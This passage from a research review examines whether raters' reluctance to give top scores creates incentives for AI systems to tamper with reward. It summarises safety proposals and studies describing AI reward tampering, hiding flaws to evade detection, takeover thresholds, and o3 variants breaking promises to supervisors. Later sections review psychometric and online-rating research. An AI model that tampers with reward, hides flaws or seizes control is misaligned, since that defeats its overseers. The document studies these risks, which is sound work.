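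Under *current-reward-function optimisation*, the agent judges future outcomes by the reward function it has now, so changing the function later would not improve a plan's score. However, an agent that foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user so that it can keep collecting rocks. To prevent this, the designer can have the agent plan as if its present reward function would guide all its future actions. The agent then neither seeks nor avoids the correction, and it collects diamonds after the correction.

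Another approach is to have the agent treat feedback as evidence about what the user really wants, and maximise what the user wants rather than the feedback itself. If the agent has an accurate model of how trustworthy each source is, it gains nothing by forging feedback, because forged feedback is not good evidence. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might still seek information in unwelcome ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

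Under these designs, raters' reluctance to give top scores would have little effect on the incentive for one kind of tampering. An agent that judges its plans by how today's raters would score the results gains nothing by planning to write a 5 into tomorrow's database, whether or not those raters ever give 5s. It could still gain by feeding the reward function false information. In another version of the grid, for example, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. Basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world rather than on the camera image fixes this only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

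The results also depend on assumptions that real systems may violate, such as the assumption that the reward function influences the world only through the agent's actions. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues left the work of turning the designs into practical algorithms and testing them to future research.

### Promising the reward in advance

Alex Mallen takes almost the opposite approach in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026). He argues that if a system has come to want high scores, developers should give it nearly everything it wants as long as they do not catch it undermining their control. Giving a high score takes almost no resources. Developers can compute a training update with a reward of 1 and never deploy the updated model, which would satisfy a system that cares about the update but not about influencing future models.

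Mallen proposes rewarding the AI during deployment if it appears to cooperate, with at most a small bonus for doing the task well. This differs from asking raters to be generous during training.

To find out how much to pay, developers would offer the system a choice on realistic tasks between a guaranteed payment S and a gamble. The gamble might give a 99% chance of the easily granted outcome the system wants most and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome, such as no payment. Developers would adjust S until the system was roughly indifferent between the two. Mallen calls the 99% figure U_satiate. If the system valued reward in proportion to its size, with 1 as the best outcome and 0 as the neutral one, S would be 0.99.

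A system with only cheap desires should then attempt a takeover only if

chance of success > U_satiate × its confidence that developers will keep paying

If U_satiate is 0.99 and the system fully trusts the developers, the threshold is 0.99. If the system is only 80% confident that they will deliver the promised reward, the threshold drops to about 0.79, so broken promises would weaken the protection. The formula also assumes that a failed attempt loses the system everything. If developers instead withheld reward for only one task after a failed attempt, while a successful attempt secured reward permanently, the threshold for an honest reward of 0.99 would be only 0.50, as the earlier table shows.

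Mallen illustrates the benefit with a scenario by Ajeya Cotra, in which a powerful AI system sometimes hides flaws in its work to get more reward. Developers catch some of this and train against it, but the training mostly teaches the system to avoid detection. They see less misbehaviour over time, and eventually the system is confident enough to seize control. In Mallen's retelling, the developers find out what the system wants and give it that at the end of every task. Hiding flaws then gains the system little and risks losing what the developers give it.

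He lists several ways the plan could go wrong. The system might be overconfident about its chances of a takeover, or it might not admit what it wants. When Mallen tried a version of the test on Claude Opus 4.6, with charity donations as payment, the model generally denied having such preferences.

Giving a system top scores might also make it try less hard, if the prospect of a higher score had kept it working after its code failed the tests ten times. Further training might restore the effort, but it might also leave the system dissatisfied with any reward that is easy to give. Reviewers of Mallen's draft disagreed sharply about this problem. Some saw no reason to expect it, and others thought it was almost certain to make the proposal fail.

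The more dangerous drawback comes from the system's other desires. Suppose 90% of its motivation is an easily satisfied desire for score and 10% is a desire for power. Once the desire for score is satisfied, the desire for power would drive its behavior, although the system would still be unusually wary of getting caught. Developers would therefore need evidence that nearly all of its unintended desires are easy to satisfy, which is much harder to get than evidence that some of them are.

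Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* makes a related proposal, which is to deliberately give the system a desire that is easy to satisfy. Before reinforcement learning begins, developers would teach the model to care about scoring well on the current task, using its written specification or specially prepared documents. When training then rewards cheating, it should strengthen this desire to score well rather than a desire to deceive or gain power. In deployment, developers would tell the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does, so its other motives, ideally helpful ones, should guide its work.

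The desired score is whatever the developer's current scoring rule would return, rather than any stored number. Similarly, a student might take pride in deserving an A even if the teacher wrote down a B by mistake. A model with exactly this motive would gain nothing by forging a database entry, but it would have to believe the developer's promise.

The proposal fails if the model cheats by reflex. A model that has learned to exit a program early whenever the tests look hard will keep doing so however high a score it expects, because it isn't exiting to raise its score. Score-seeking might also displace the helpful motives during training. And if the model learns its skills mainly as ways to raise its score, it may use them less once the score is guaranteed.

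### Whether trained systems value reward at all

All of this assumes that a trained system chooses actions for the reward they will bring. Alex Turner disputed this assumption in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as those for recognising and grabbing trash. The robot has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so training has not strengthened any such motive.

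The robot might later fully understand the button and still leave it alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of picking up trash. A robot that cares about trash would count that as a loss. Turner doesn't claim this holds for every possible agent. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximiser, would seize control of its reward unless it had something like a constant reward function. But Turner doubts that real training produces anything resembling AIXI.

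If Turner is right, the gap below the top score matters only through behaviour that occurs in training. In the formula for training with a KL penalty, a behaviour with starting odds of zero keeps odds of zero, however large the gap. Turner accepts that a robot that happened to hit the button early on would become more likely to hit it again, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the consequences.

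In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen replies that no system could become far better than people at maximising reward across many unfamiliar tasks without in some sense trying to. An agent playing a series of new video games, for example, has to treat the score as information about what it should be doing, and it could then interfere with that information. Turner had pointed out that evolution selected people for reproductive success without making it their main aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and selects only on what has really happened, whereas a training program can test behaviour against imagined situations. Bengio and colleagues add that a system could work out from its knowledge of computers that tampering would succeed, even if it had never tampered before.

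In a later essay, Turner withdrew the original case's assumption that a system would form other motives before it knew what reward was. Language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the beginning. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. By his strict standard, a reward-seeking system would have to choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, more than 70% of the time and in varied settings, and would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. Passing a coding test by writing in the expected answers doesn't count. As evidence for his prediction, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which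 a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Trained systems can also tamper more than the theory of optimal planning predicts. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained simple agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned extra reward for relieving artificial needs, such as a need to explore, and some had an action that reset all the needs at once. No agent could collect more than 0.75 per episode from its needs, and solving the task could always bring a higher total. In the layouts Metoyer checked, the best strategy used the reset at most twice and still reached the goal. Yet agents with the reset learned to solve the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. The higher reward for honest work was not enough to prevent this because these agents never learned how much higher it was.

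*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides the most direct evidence against a strong reading of Turner. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training and further trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders preferred finishing the task. The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

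A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they had described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Beliefs about the grader therefore affected how these models behaved, and had a larger effect after more training. This does not meet Turner's test, because a model that breaks a promise in order to finish a task has not given up the task for the reward. But a model that acts on what it believes a grader rewards could respond to a gap it had only read about, even if it had never gained from one in training.

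## Psychometric studies of how people use the ends of a scale

The highest score honest work can get depends on the people who rate it. Psychologists have studied rating habits for decades, mostly in questionnaires, exams and sports judging rather than AI training. They have found that some people use the ends of a scale much more than others, and that the same person tends to avoid the ends early in a series of judgements. An AI system's incentive to bypass a rater depends on whether she avoids only the top score or the bottom one as well, but most of this research counts both ends together.

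### Reluctance as a high last threshold

Suppose a rater has a private sense of how good each answer is, with a threshold between each score and the next. A rater who is reluctant to give a 5 has an unusually high last threshold, the one between 4 and 5. The standard statistical version of this idea is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989, building on work by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. For any score k and the score just below it, the model sets

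ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − C − F_k

This is the earlier equation from Jin and Eckes with centrality fixed at 1. P_k is the probability of score k, B is quality, D is difficulty, C is severity and F_k is the threshold. *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, from Winsteps, which publishes a program that fits the model, explains that the model treats each rater as an independent expert rather than a "scoring machine". Two raters can therefore differ in severity without either being wrong.

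Raw scores alone don't show whether a rater is severe or the work is weak, but the model can separate the two if the raters score some of the same answers. Suppose Anna and Ben both score 100 equally good answers from one chatbot. Of the answers Anna scores 4 or 5, 60% get a 5, compared with 20% for Ben. The log-odds of a 5 rather than a 4 are therefore 0.41 for Anna and −1.39 for Ben. Quality, difficulty and threshold are the same for both raters, so they cancel out when we subtract one value from the other, and Ben is about 1.8 log-odds units more severe.

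Ben then scores a second chatbot by himself, and Anna scores a third. Each gives 20% of the answers a 5. The second chatbot is as good as the first, and Anna would have given 60% of its answers a 5. The third is about 1.8 units worse. Without the 100 shared answers, the second and third chatbots would look equally good, and nobody could tell whether Ben was harsh or his chatbot was weak.

This method compares raters with one another. If every rater were equally reluctant to give a 5, the model would estimate a high last threshold for all of them, but a developer could not tell from that estimate whether their standard was reasonable.

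The model also shows how avoiding the top score differs from avoiding both ends. The table gives its predictions for four invented raters scoring excellent work (B = 2) and poor work (B = −2) on a criterion of difficulty 0. The neutral rater's thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The severe rater has the same thresholds and a severity of 1. The central rater's thresholds are twice as far apart as the neutral rater's. The top-avoiding rater differs from the neutral one only in the last threshold, which is 3.5. The final column applies the break-even formula to tampering, assuming that a caught attempt scores the same as poor work.

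| Rater | Chance that excellent work gets a 5 | Average for excellent work | Average for poor work | Tampering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 57% | 4.48 | 1.52 | p = 0.85 |
| Severe | 26% | 3.87 | 1.21 | p = 0.70 |
| Central | 21% | 3.98 | 2.02 | p = 0.66 |
| Top-avoiding | 15% | 3.97 | 1.52 | p = 0.71 |

The central and top-avoiding raters give excellent work almost the same average score, so they leave about the same gap above it. But the central rater gives poor work half a point more than the top-avoiding rater does, so an AI system loses less under the central rater if it tries to tamper and fails.

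### Detecting raters who avoid the top

Researchers have better tools for finding central raters than for finding top-avoiding ones. One common check uses two statistics, infit and outfit, to measure how far a rater's scores scatter around the model's predictions, where 1 means the expected amount of scatter. Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior* explains that central raters are usually too predictable, so their values fall noticeably below 1.

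Jin and Eckes tested infit in simulations and on ratings from a large speaking test, and concluded that it is unsuitable for this purpose. It was most misleading when some scoring criteria were much harder than others, probably because the model then predicts high scores on the easy criteria and low scores on the hard ones. A rater who gives 3s on both departs from both predictions, and so looks erratic rather than predictable.

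A more direct approach is to estimate separate thresholds for each rater. Myford and Wolfe describe hybrid models that do this in *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*. A central rater's thresholds are unusually far apart, because she needs very good work to give a 5 and very bad work to give a 1. In *Detecting Rater Effects under Rating Designs with Varying Levels of Missingness*, Stafford, Wolfe and colleagues (2018) used the standard deviation of each rater's thresholds to flag central raters. The method missed few central raters and wrongly flagged few others, even when some ratings were missing.

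However, a researcher using the same measure could mistake a top-avoiding rater for a central one. For the raters in the table, the standard deviation of the thresholds is 1.9 for the top-avoiding rater, which is closer to the central rater's 2.2 than to the neutral rater's 1.1, even though the top-avoiding rater treats poor work just as the neutral rater does. To tell top-avoiding and central raters apart, the researcher would have to look at the last threshold by itself.

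The usual psychometric vocabulary has no separate term for avoiding top scores. *Detecting Rater Effects with a Multi-Faceted Rating Scale Model* (1997) describes the most commonly cited rater effects with three dimensions: accuracy to randomness, harshness to leniency, and centrality to extremism. The closest term may be restriction of range, which *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003) uses for raters who keep to a narrow band of scores anywhere on the scale.

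These methods should work as well for paid annotators as for examiners, provided the developer has several annotators score some of the same answers. The studies of rating habits are harder to apply to annotators, because many of those studies asked people about their own attitudes.

### How much people differ, and for how long

Researchers have found individual differences in extreme response style, the tendency to choose the end points of a scale, almost everywhere they have looked. Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2026), in *How Extreme Is It Anyways?*, analysed 1,457 datasets from the questionnaires in PISA, an international assessment of students aged about 15. Each dataset contained one country's responses to one four-option attitude scale in one year. They compared a model in which a student's answers depend only on the attitude in question with six models that also include this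 tendency, using measures that reward a close fit and penalise complexity. In every dataset, one of these six models scored best.

Schoenmakers and colleagues point out that extreme response style has no natural neutral point, so researchers can detect differences between people but not whether students avoid the ends on average. Their models also assume that a person drawn to one end of the scale is equally drawn to the other, which would not fit a student who often chose "strongly disagree" but never "strongly agree". The result is strong evidence that people differ in how they use the end points, but it provides little evidence about whether they avoid the top alone.

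These habits are fairly stable. *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* (2016) used random sets of questions from a German panel study to measure extreme responding and the tendency to agree with statements. On average, lasting differences between people explained 49% to 59% of the variation in these two styles at any one time. In *The Stability of Individual Response Styles*, Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert gave the same people two questionnaires a year apart, each with different random questions, and also found that an important part of response style was stable.

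Random questions help because a person with strong political opinions has good reason to give extreme answers about politics. Greenleaf addressed the same problem in *Measuring Extreme Response Style*, which used surveys of American consumers from 1975 and 1987. He proposed counting extreme answers to questions that are uncorrelated with one another and receive extreme answers equally often.

If annotators resemble these survey respondents, a developer could learn something lasting about a rater from her past scores. But roughly half the variation in the German study was not stable, so one batch of harsh scores would be weak evidence about the next. Even a habit that is stable over time in attitude surveys may not carry over to scoring other people's work, or a chatbot's.

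Paying and training raters may not remove these habits. *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models*, a recent tutorial, distinguishes response styles, which are closely connected to the rating format itself, from careless answers and attempts to look good, which vary with the stakes or the demands of the task.

### Country, education and language

Countries differ less in how people use rating scales than stereotypes might suggest. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) compared 5,162 students in their eleventh year of school in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. The students answered 57 questions about school, their parents and themselves on seven-point scales. The table shows how many times the average student chose the midpoint or either end.

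| | Japan | Taiwan | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint (4) | 17.0 | 15.0 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Either end (1 or 7) | 13.0 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 15.0 |

American students chose an end of the scale 2.0 to 2.6 more times on average than Japanese, Taiwanese and Canadian students, a difference of about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. The other three groups did not differ significantly from one another. In the three countries where the researchers asked about individualism, students who endorsed it more strongly chose the ends more often, but the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.24.

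Chen and colleagues then merged the three lowest scores and the three highest, so an extreme answer counted the same as a milder one on the same side. Most comparisons between countries hardly changed. The exception was the comparison between Canada and the United States, where the number of questions with a significant difference fell from 27 to 16. An annotator's nationality would therefore be a poor predictor of how readily she gives a 5.

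Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that more educated people usually give fewer extreme answers. One study found this pattern nearly worldwide, but two others found no effect. Findings on the effects of age and gender are inconsistent. People who answer in a second language use the ends of the scale less and the midpoint more, while people who care about the topic use the ends more.

These results suggest that a highly educated annotator working in a second language might give fewer 5s and fewer 1s than other annotators. But unlike a student rating her enjoyment of mathematics, an annotator often has instructions about what deserves the top score. Clear instructions could make these background differences matter less.

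### Raters who compare answers with one another

A rater's use of the top score also depends on what else she has seen. Range-frequency theory, which Allen Parducci set out in 1965, describes a judgement as a weighted average of two comparisons:

judgement = w × range value + (1 − w) × frequency value

The range value is the item's position between the worst item in the set (0) and the best (1). The frequency value is the share of the other items that it ranks above.

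Suppose w is 0.5 and a rater sees five answers with qualities of 20, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The answer at 80 is three-quarters of the way up the range and beats two of the other four, so the rater judges it at 0.625, or 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. In a weaker set, with qualities of 20, 30, 40, 80 and 100, the same answer beats three of the other four, so the rater judges it at 0.75, or 4.0.

The best answer in each set gets a 5. But if the rater sets the top of the range at an imagined ideal answer with a quality of 140, the answer at 100 has a range value of 0.67, and its score falls to 4.3. In this version of the theory, a reserved gap can come from a rater's idea of a perfect answer.

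The theory also implies that better work may not earn higher scores for long. If every answer improves by 20 points and the rater's idea of the worst and best answers also moves up by 20, all the scores stay the same. A system could still raise its scores by giving better answers than the others in the set, but general improvement would not close the gap to 5, while tampering would. A scoring guide with fixed examples of each score should weaken this effect for trained annotators, because it gives them a range that does not move with the system's answers.

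### Saving the top score for later

Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, argue that raters also look ahead. A professor who gives the first student an A would have to give the same grade to a later student who did much better. A B leaves her room to give a higher grade. She has the same reason to avoid an early F.

In two experiments, 85 students and 16 professors graded videos of oral exams in sets of six, with the same performances shown either first or fifth. A good performance received an A 11.5% of the time in fifth place and never in first place. A poor performance received an F 30.6% of the time in fifth place and 22.4% in first. Measured separately, both the top and bottom grades were used less often early in the set.

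A further experiment, *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments*, tested whether expecting to make more judgements is enough to cause this. Gymnastics judges rated one performance as bad, average or good. Of the 21 judges who expected to rate only that performance, nine called it bad and three called it good. Of the 20 who expected to rate eight performances, four called it bad and one called it good. Extreme judgements fell significantly overall, but only two fewer judges called the performance good.

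This result favours the explanation over a rival one, in which raters compare early performances with the best and worst they remember. Memory would affect both groups equally, since neither had yet seen another performance in the series.

Professional experience doesn't seem to prevent the effect. Unkelbach and Memmert had referees from the German Football Association judge ten fouls that experts had chosen as having about an even chance of deserving a yellow card. Referees who saw the fouls in match order gave a card 36.4% of the time, compared with 47.3% for referees who judged each foul by itself, in random order. A yellow card is a punishment, so this is evidence about the harsh end of a scale.

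Unkelbach and Memmert expect the effect to be stronger when quality is ambiguous, the series is long and the judgements have consequences. All three conditions could apply to annotators. But an annotator who scores thousands of answers gives only a small share of her scores at the beginning, unless she treats each shift or new project as a fresh series. Researchers do not yet know what people count as a series. Preliminary evidence suggests that judging everything at the end could help, but this is hardly practical for thousands of answers. The alternative is to have raters judge each answer separately, as the referees in the random-order group did.

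Raters may also become more generous with experience. *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* found that judges' scores rose over 20 seasons of a television dance competition, and that professors' grades rose as they repeated a course. The dancers and students may have improved, but ratings also rose when people rated short stories in random order over two weeks. *Save the last dance for me* reports that contestants who performed later received higher scores in the Eurovision Song Contest and in major figure skating competitions. *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects* (2023), a study of legal decisions, found that later decisions were more lenient, especially among more experienced decision-makers.

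Raters who grow more lenient score poor work higher over time, whereas raters who stop saving extreme scores for later score it lower. In both cases, excellent work becomes more likely to get a top score. If a developer uses the same annotators for months, the reserved gap may therefore shrink and the system's scores rise, even if the scale and the quality of the system's work stay the same.

### What happens when the scale changes

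People may avoid an option simply because it is the last one available. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) describes seven studies with 5,279 participants, who in most of the studies adjusted a starting number up to some limit. In one study, participants were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when 6 was the most they could choose than when they could go up to 15, even though the limit was irrelevant to the right answer. The participants were not rating the quality of anything, so this is only indirect evidence about top scores.

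Studies disagree on whether longer scales make people use the ends less. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas describe one study in which extreme answers became less common as the number of options rose from four to seven. Kieruj and Moors, in *Response style behavior*, varied the length from five points to eleven and found no such effect. Labels may explain the difference. Kieruj and Moors labelled only the end points, while the other study also tested scales with every point labelled and found that this reduced extreme answers.

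Longer scales can also reduce differences between groups in how often they choose end points. In *Effects of Culture and Response Format on Extreme Response Style*, Hui and Triandis (1989) gave Hispanic and non-Hispanic participants questionnaires with either five-point or ten-point scales. According to MeasuringU, the participants were navy recruits rating their supervisors. Hispanic recruits were more than twice as likely as non-Hispanic recruits to choose an end point on the five-point scale, but not on the ten-point one. The task is closer to annotation than those in most of the survey research, because the recruits were judging someone else.

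*An Analysis of Response Patterns to the Ten Point Scalometer* cites research by Schwarz and colleagues in which changing only the numbers printed on an eleven-point scale changed how people answered.

*Scaling Down Inequality* (Rivera and Tilcsik, 2019) provides the clearest evidence about the top score in particular. Rivera and Tilcsik studied a North American university that changed its student ratings of teachers from a ten-point scale to a six-point one. On the ten-point scale, students in the most male-dominated fields rated women lower than men and were less willing to give women a 10. The gap largely disappeared on the six-point scale.

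The teachers or their courses might have changed at the same time, so Rivera and Tilcsik also ran an experiment. All participants read the same lecture transcript, but the researchers randomly varied the teacher's gender and the length of the scale. The gender gap again appeared on the ten-point scale and not on the six-point one.

Their explanation is that a "perfect 10" suggests brilliance or flawlessness, which stereotypes associate more with men. A 6 out of 6 doesn't have that association, so raters can give it to a woman they consider very good without implying that she is brilliant. The shorter scale gave raters less opportunity to express their beliefs about women in a number, but it did not necessarily change those beliefs.

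Raters' threshold for giving the top score can therefore depend on what the top number means to them and whose work they are rating, even when the quality is the same. An annotator who thinks a chatbot cannot be brilliant might withhold a 10 from it, though Rivera and Tilcsik did not test this. Their raters were students without an annotator's training, and a scoring guide that defines a 10 as "correct and complete" might remove much of its special meaning. The comparison also cannot fully separate the effect of that meaning from the effect of the number of points on the scale, because both changed together.

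Shortening a scale also changes scores through arithmetic alone. Suppose a rater senses quality on a range from 0 to 1, and each scale divides that range into equal bands. An answer at 0.87 gets 9 on a 10-point scale but 6 on a 6-point scale. If the developer rescales both scales to run from 0 to 1, switching to the shorter one raises the answer's reward from 0.89 to 1, the maximum. An answer at 0.82 also gets 9 on the 10-point scale but only 5 on the 6-point scale, so its reward falls from 0.89 to 0.80.

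If every attempt to bypass the raters succeeded, the KL-penalty formula with a beta of 0.05 implies that a gap of 0.11 would multiply the odds of bypassing by about 9, and a gap of 0.20 by about 55. A shorter scale could therefore remove the incentive to bypass raters for a system that already gives excellent answers, but strengthen it for a system whose answers are just short of excellent.

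## Ratings in markets and workplaces

On many websites where customers rate strangers, the top score is the most common one. According to figures collected in *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020), nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017 had a five-star rating, and the median seller on eBay has 100% positive feedback. *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb* (Zervas, Proserpio and Byers) covers about 200,000 listings from 2015 and about a million from 2018, all with at least three reviews. Rounded to the nearest half star, the average rating was 4.5 or 5 stars for 94% of listings in 2015 and 91% in 2018.

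The average Airbnb listing has 4.7 stars. A guest who withholds the fifth star gives at most 4, so a listing can average 4.7 only if at least 70% of its ratings are 5s. Most of these guests are therefore willing to give the top score. If the people who rate AI systems were as generous, honest work would already score close to the maximum, and a system would have little to gain by bypassing them. But several of the reasons for guests' generosity don't apply to someone paid to rate a chatbot.

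### Who chooses to rate

Online reviews tend to be very positive, with a small but noticeable number of very negative ones and few in between. Zervas and colleagues note that researchers call this a J-shaped distribution. On Amazon in 2005, between 72% and 78% of ratings for books, DVDs and videos were 4 or 5 stars.

Online ratings are high partly because people mostly buy things they expect to like. Buyers with mild opinions also tend not to write reviews, which leaves fewer scores in the middle of the scale. In one experiment, everyone in a group had to review the same music CD, whether or not they would have bought it. Only 3% gave it 5 stars and 7% gave it 1 star, with most scores in between. The same CD's ratings on Amazon were J-shaped and had a higher average. When Airbnb offered guests a $25 coupon for writing a review, more guests wrote one and the average rating fell.

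A paid annotator is much like the people in the CD experiment, because she rates whatever the developer assigns her. Her scores should therefore be less positive than those of people who choose what to buy and whether to review it. The 3% figure isn't evidence of a practical ceiling, though, since few participants may have thought the CD was excellent.

### Why low scores are hard to give

Self-selection explains less in the online labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied, where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming and data entry. Over the platform's history, 81.8% of employers left feedback when they could. They scored each freelancer from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including skill, communication and keeping to the schedule. The platform combined these scores into a weighted average, so a perfect 5 required the top score on all six. The share of contracts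 with a perfect 5 rose from 33% at the start of the data to 85% at the end. The average rose from 3.74 in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016.

Employers' average rating of freelancers rose by 0.90 points between 2006 and 2016, from 3.96 to 4.86. To check whether the freelancers had improved, Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early data to predict an employer's numerical score from the written comments, then applied it to later comments. The model predicted an average of only 4.25 from the 2016 comments. The remaining 0.61 points, about two-thirds of the rise, came from employers giving higher scores for work they described in the same way. For example, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. If the comments also became more flattering, the true inflation was larger.

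The platform also asked employers, in confidence, whether they would hire the same freelancer again. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", although fewer than 4% gave a public score of 3 stars or less. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% publicly gave 4 stars or more. But even in private, 66% chose the most favourable answer, "definitely yes". Employers had picked these freelancers themselves, so many probably had good reason to be satisfied. Still, the private answers are better evidence than the public scores against a general reluctance to use the top of the scale, because a harsh private answer would not have harmed the freelancer.

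Employers might inflate public scores because they fear retaliation or because they don't want to hurt the freelancer. A change to the platform helped separate these motives. In March 2015, after about ten months of collecting private scores from 0 to 10, the platform began publishing each freelancer's average. It updated the average only after every five new scores, so a freelancer could not easily tell who had given which. Private scores started rising immediately, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Since employers were still nearly anonymous, Filippas and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to guilt about harming someone's prospects. In their simplest comparison, the gap between actual scores and those predicted from comments at first grew by only 0.13 points, or about 8% of a standard deviation, but it continued to widen in later months.

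Fear of retaliation seems to matter less. In July 2014 Airbnb began revealing hosts' and guests' reviews of each other at the same time, so that neither side could retaliate in its own review. Filippas and colleagues cite an experiment in which this reduced the share of five-star ratings by only 1.2%. The labour market had used simultaneous reviews since it opened, but its scores still rose.

They also offer a simple model of an employer's choice after a bad experience. Telling the truth is worth b to her. A bad rating lowers the freelancer's next wage by Δw, and she feels a fraction c of that loss herself. She gives a false good rating if

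b ≤ c × Δw

Suppose half of all freelancers succeed at 80% of jobs and the other half at 20%, and a successful job is worth 1. If every employer rates honestly, a freelancer with a good rating can expect a wage of 0.68 and one with a bad rating 0.32, so a bad rating costs the freelancer 0.36. An employer who feels half of that loss will give a good rating for a failed job unless honesty is worth more than 0.18 to her.

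If every employer lies, a good rating gives no information about the freelancer and earns 0.50, so the cost of a bad rating falls to 0.18. With only two possible scores, inflation therefore makes an honest bad rating less harmful to the freelancer. On a five-star scale, however, a 4 can start to look like a bad rating once almost everyone has a 5, so employers who want to spare a freelancer have to give a 5. Filippas and colleagues think this is why scores kept rising.

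When an annotator scores a chatbot's answers, c × Δw is normally zero because her scores don't lower anyone's wage. On this model, she should be about as frank as the employers were in private. But if the chatbot pleads with her not to get it shut down, she may feel sorry for it, which would raise c.

### Where top scores are rarer

TripAdvisor uses the same five-star scale as Airbnb, but its hotel ratings are much lower. Zervas and colleagues compared the two sites in 2015.

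| Type of property | Average rating | Share with 4.5 or 5 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb listings | 4.7 | 94% |
| TripAdvisor vacation rentals | 4.6 | 84% |
| TripAdvisor bed and breakfasts | 4.2 | 56% |
| TripAdvisor hotels | 3.8 | 26% |

Only 4% of the hotels had an average of 5 stars, compared with more than half of the Airbnb listings. Hotel guests may still often give a 5, because a hotel's average can be well below 5 even when 5 is its most common score. For example, a hotel would average 3.8 if 40% of its guests gave it 5 stars, 25% gave 4, 20% gave 3, 5% gave 2 and 10% gave 1.

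The type of property explains much more of the difference between Airbnb and hotel ratings than the website does. Zervas and colleagues matched 2,234 Airbnb listings to properties on TripAdvisor in 2015, most of them vacation rentals or bed and breakfasts, and found that they averaged 4.7 stars on Airbnb and 4.6 on TripAdvisor. Hotels may satisfy their guests less often than private homes do, but guests may also be more tactful about a person than about a company. Proserpio told PYMNTS, a news site about payments, that guests who like their host give a good review even when the stay was not amazing. Filippas and colleagues likewise expect less inflation in reviews of products and restaurants, where the rater has no personal dealings with the person a bad score would hurt.

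Top scores are therefore most common when raters chose what to rate, dealt with a particular person and know that a low score could harm that person. Hotel reviewers usually haven't dealt with one particular person, and annotators usually meet none of these conditions.

This difference in average ratings could have a large effect on an optimizer. With the rescaled ratings and the beta of 0.05 used earlier, an honest score of 4.85, the freelancers' average, is about 0.04 below the top score, and training multiplies the odds of a bypass that always succeeds by about 2. With an honest score of 3.8, the hotels' average, the gap is 0.30 and training multiplies those odds by about 400.

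Raters who score bad work generously, as the unhappy employers did when they publicly gave 4 or 5 stars, undo some of this protection. If honest work gets 4.85, successful tampering gets 5 and a caught attempt gets 1, tampering raises the expected score only if it succeeds more than 96% of the time. If a caught attempt still gets a 4, the threshold falls to 85%.

### Managers who inflate or compress scores

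Managers' scores often determine bonuses and promotions, but they depend heavily on which manager gives them. In the company data in *Supervisors and performance systems*, some supervisors gave high ratings regardless of the quality of their incoming team, while others gave low ones. Working for a supervisor who was one standard deviation more generous raised an employee's probability of a "commendable" or "outstanding" rating by 32%. Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli (2016) point out that severe ratings can leave hard work unrewarded and lenient ones can reward people who did little.

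In *The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases*, Bol (2011) examined how such habits affect later work. She used data from five branches of a Dutch financial services company that introduced a new bonus plan in 2003. Managers scored employees on both objective measures, such as production figures, and subjective ones, such as competence. Bol treated a manager as lenient if the subjective scores were higher than expected from the objective ones, and as compressing scores if they were less spread out. She then compared employees' performance in 2003 and 2004.

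Employees improved less when their managers compressed scores, but performed better afterwards when their managers were lenient, contrary to the usual economic prediction that inflated scores weaken incentives. Bol argues that generous scores seem fairer to employees, who then work harder. However, managers were more lenient towards weak performers, and some of the improvement might have happened anyway, because people often do better after an unusually bad year.

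Only the result about compression seems likely to apply to AI training, since feeling fairly treated does not make a chatbot try harder in training. If a manager gives good work a 3 and excellent work a 4, rather than a 3 and a 5, an employee has half as much to gain from becoming excellent. Training on such scores also rewards the improvement half as much, unless the method rescales them. Leniency that adds a point to every score does not change the reward for improving, because the differences between scores stay the same.

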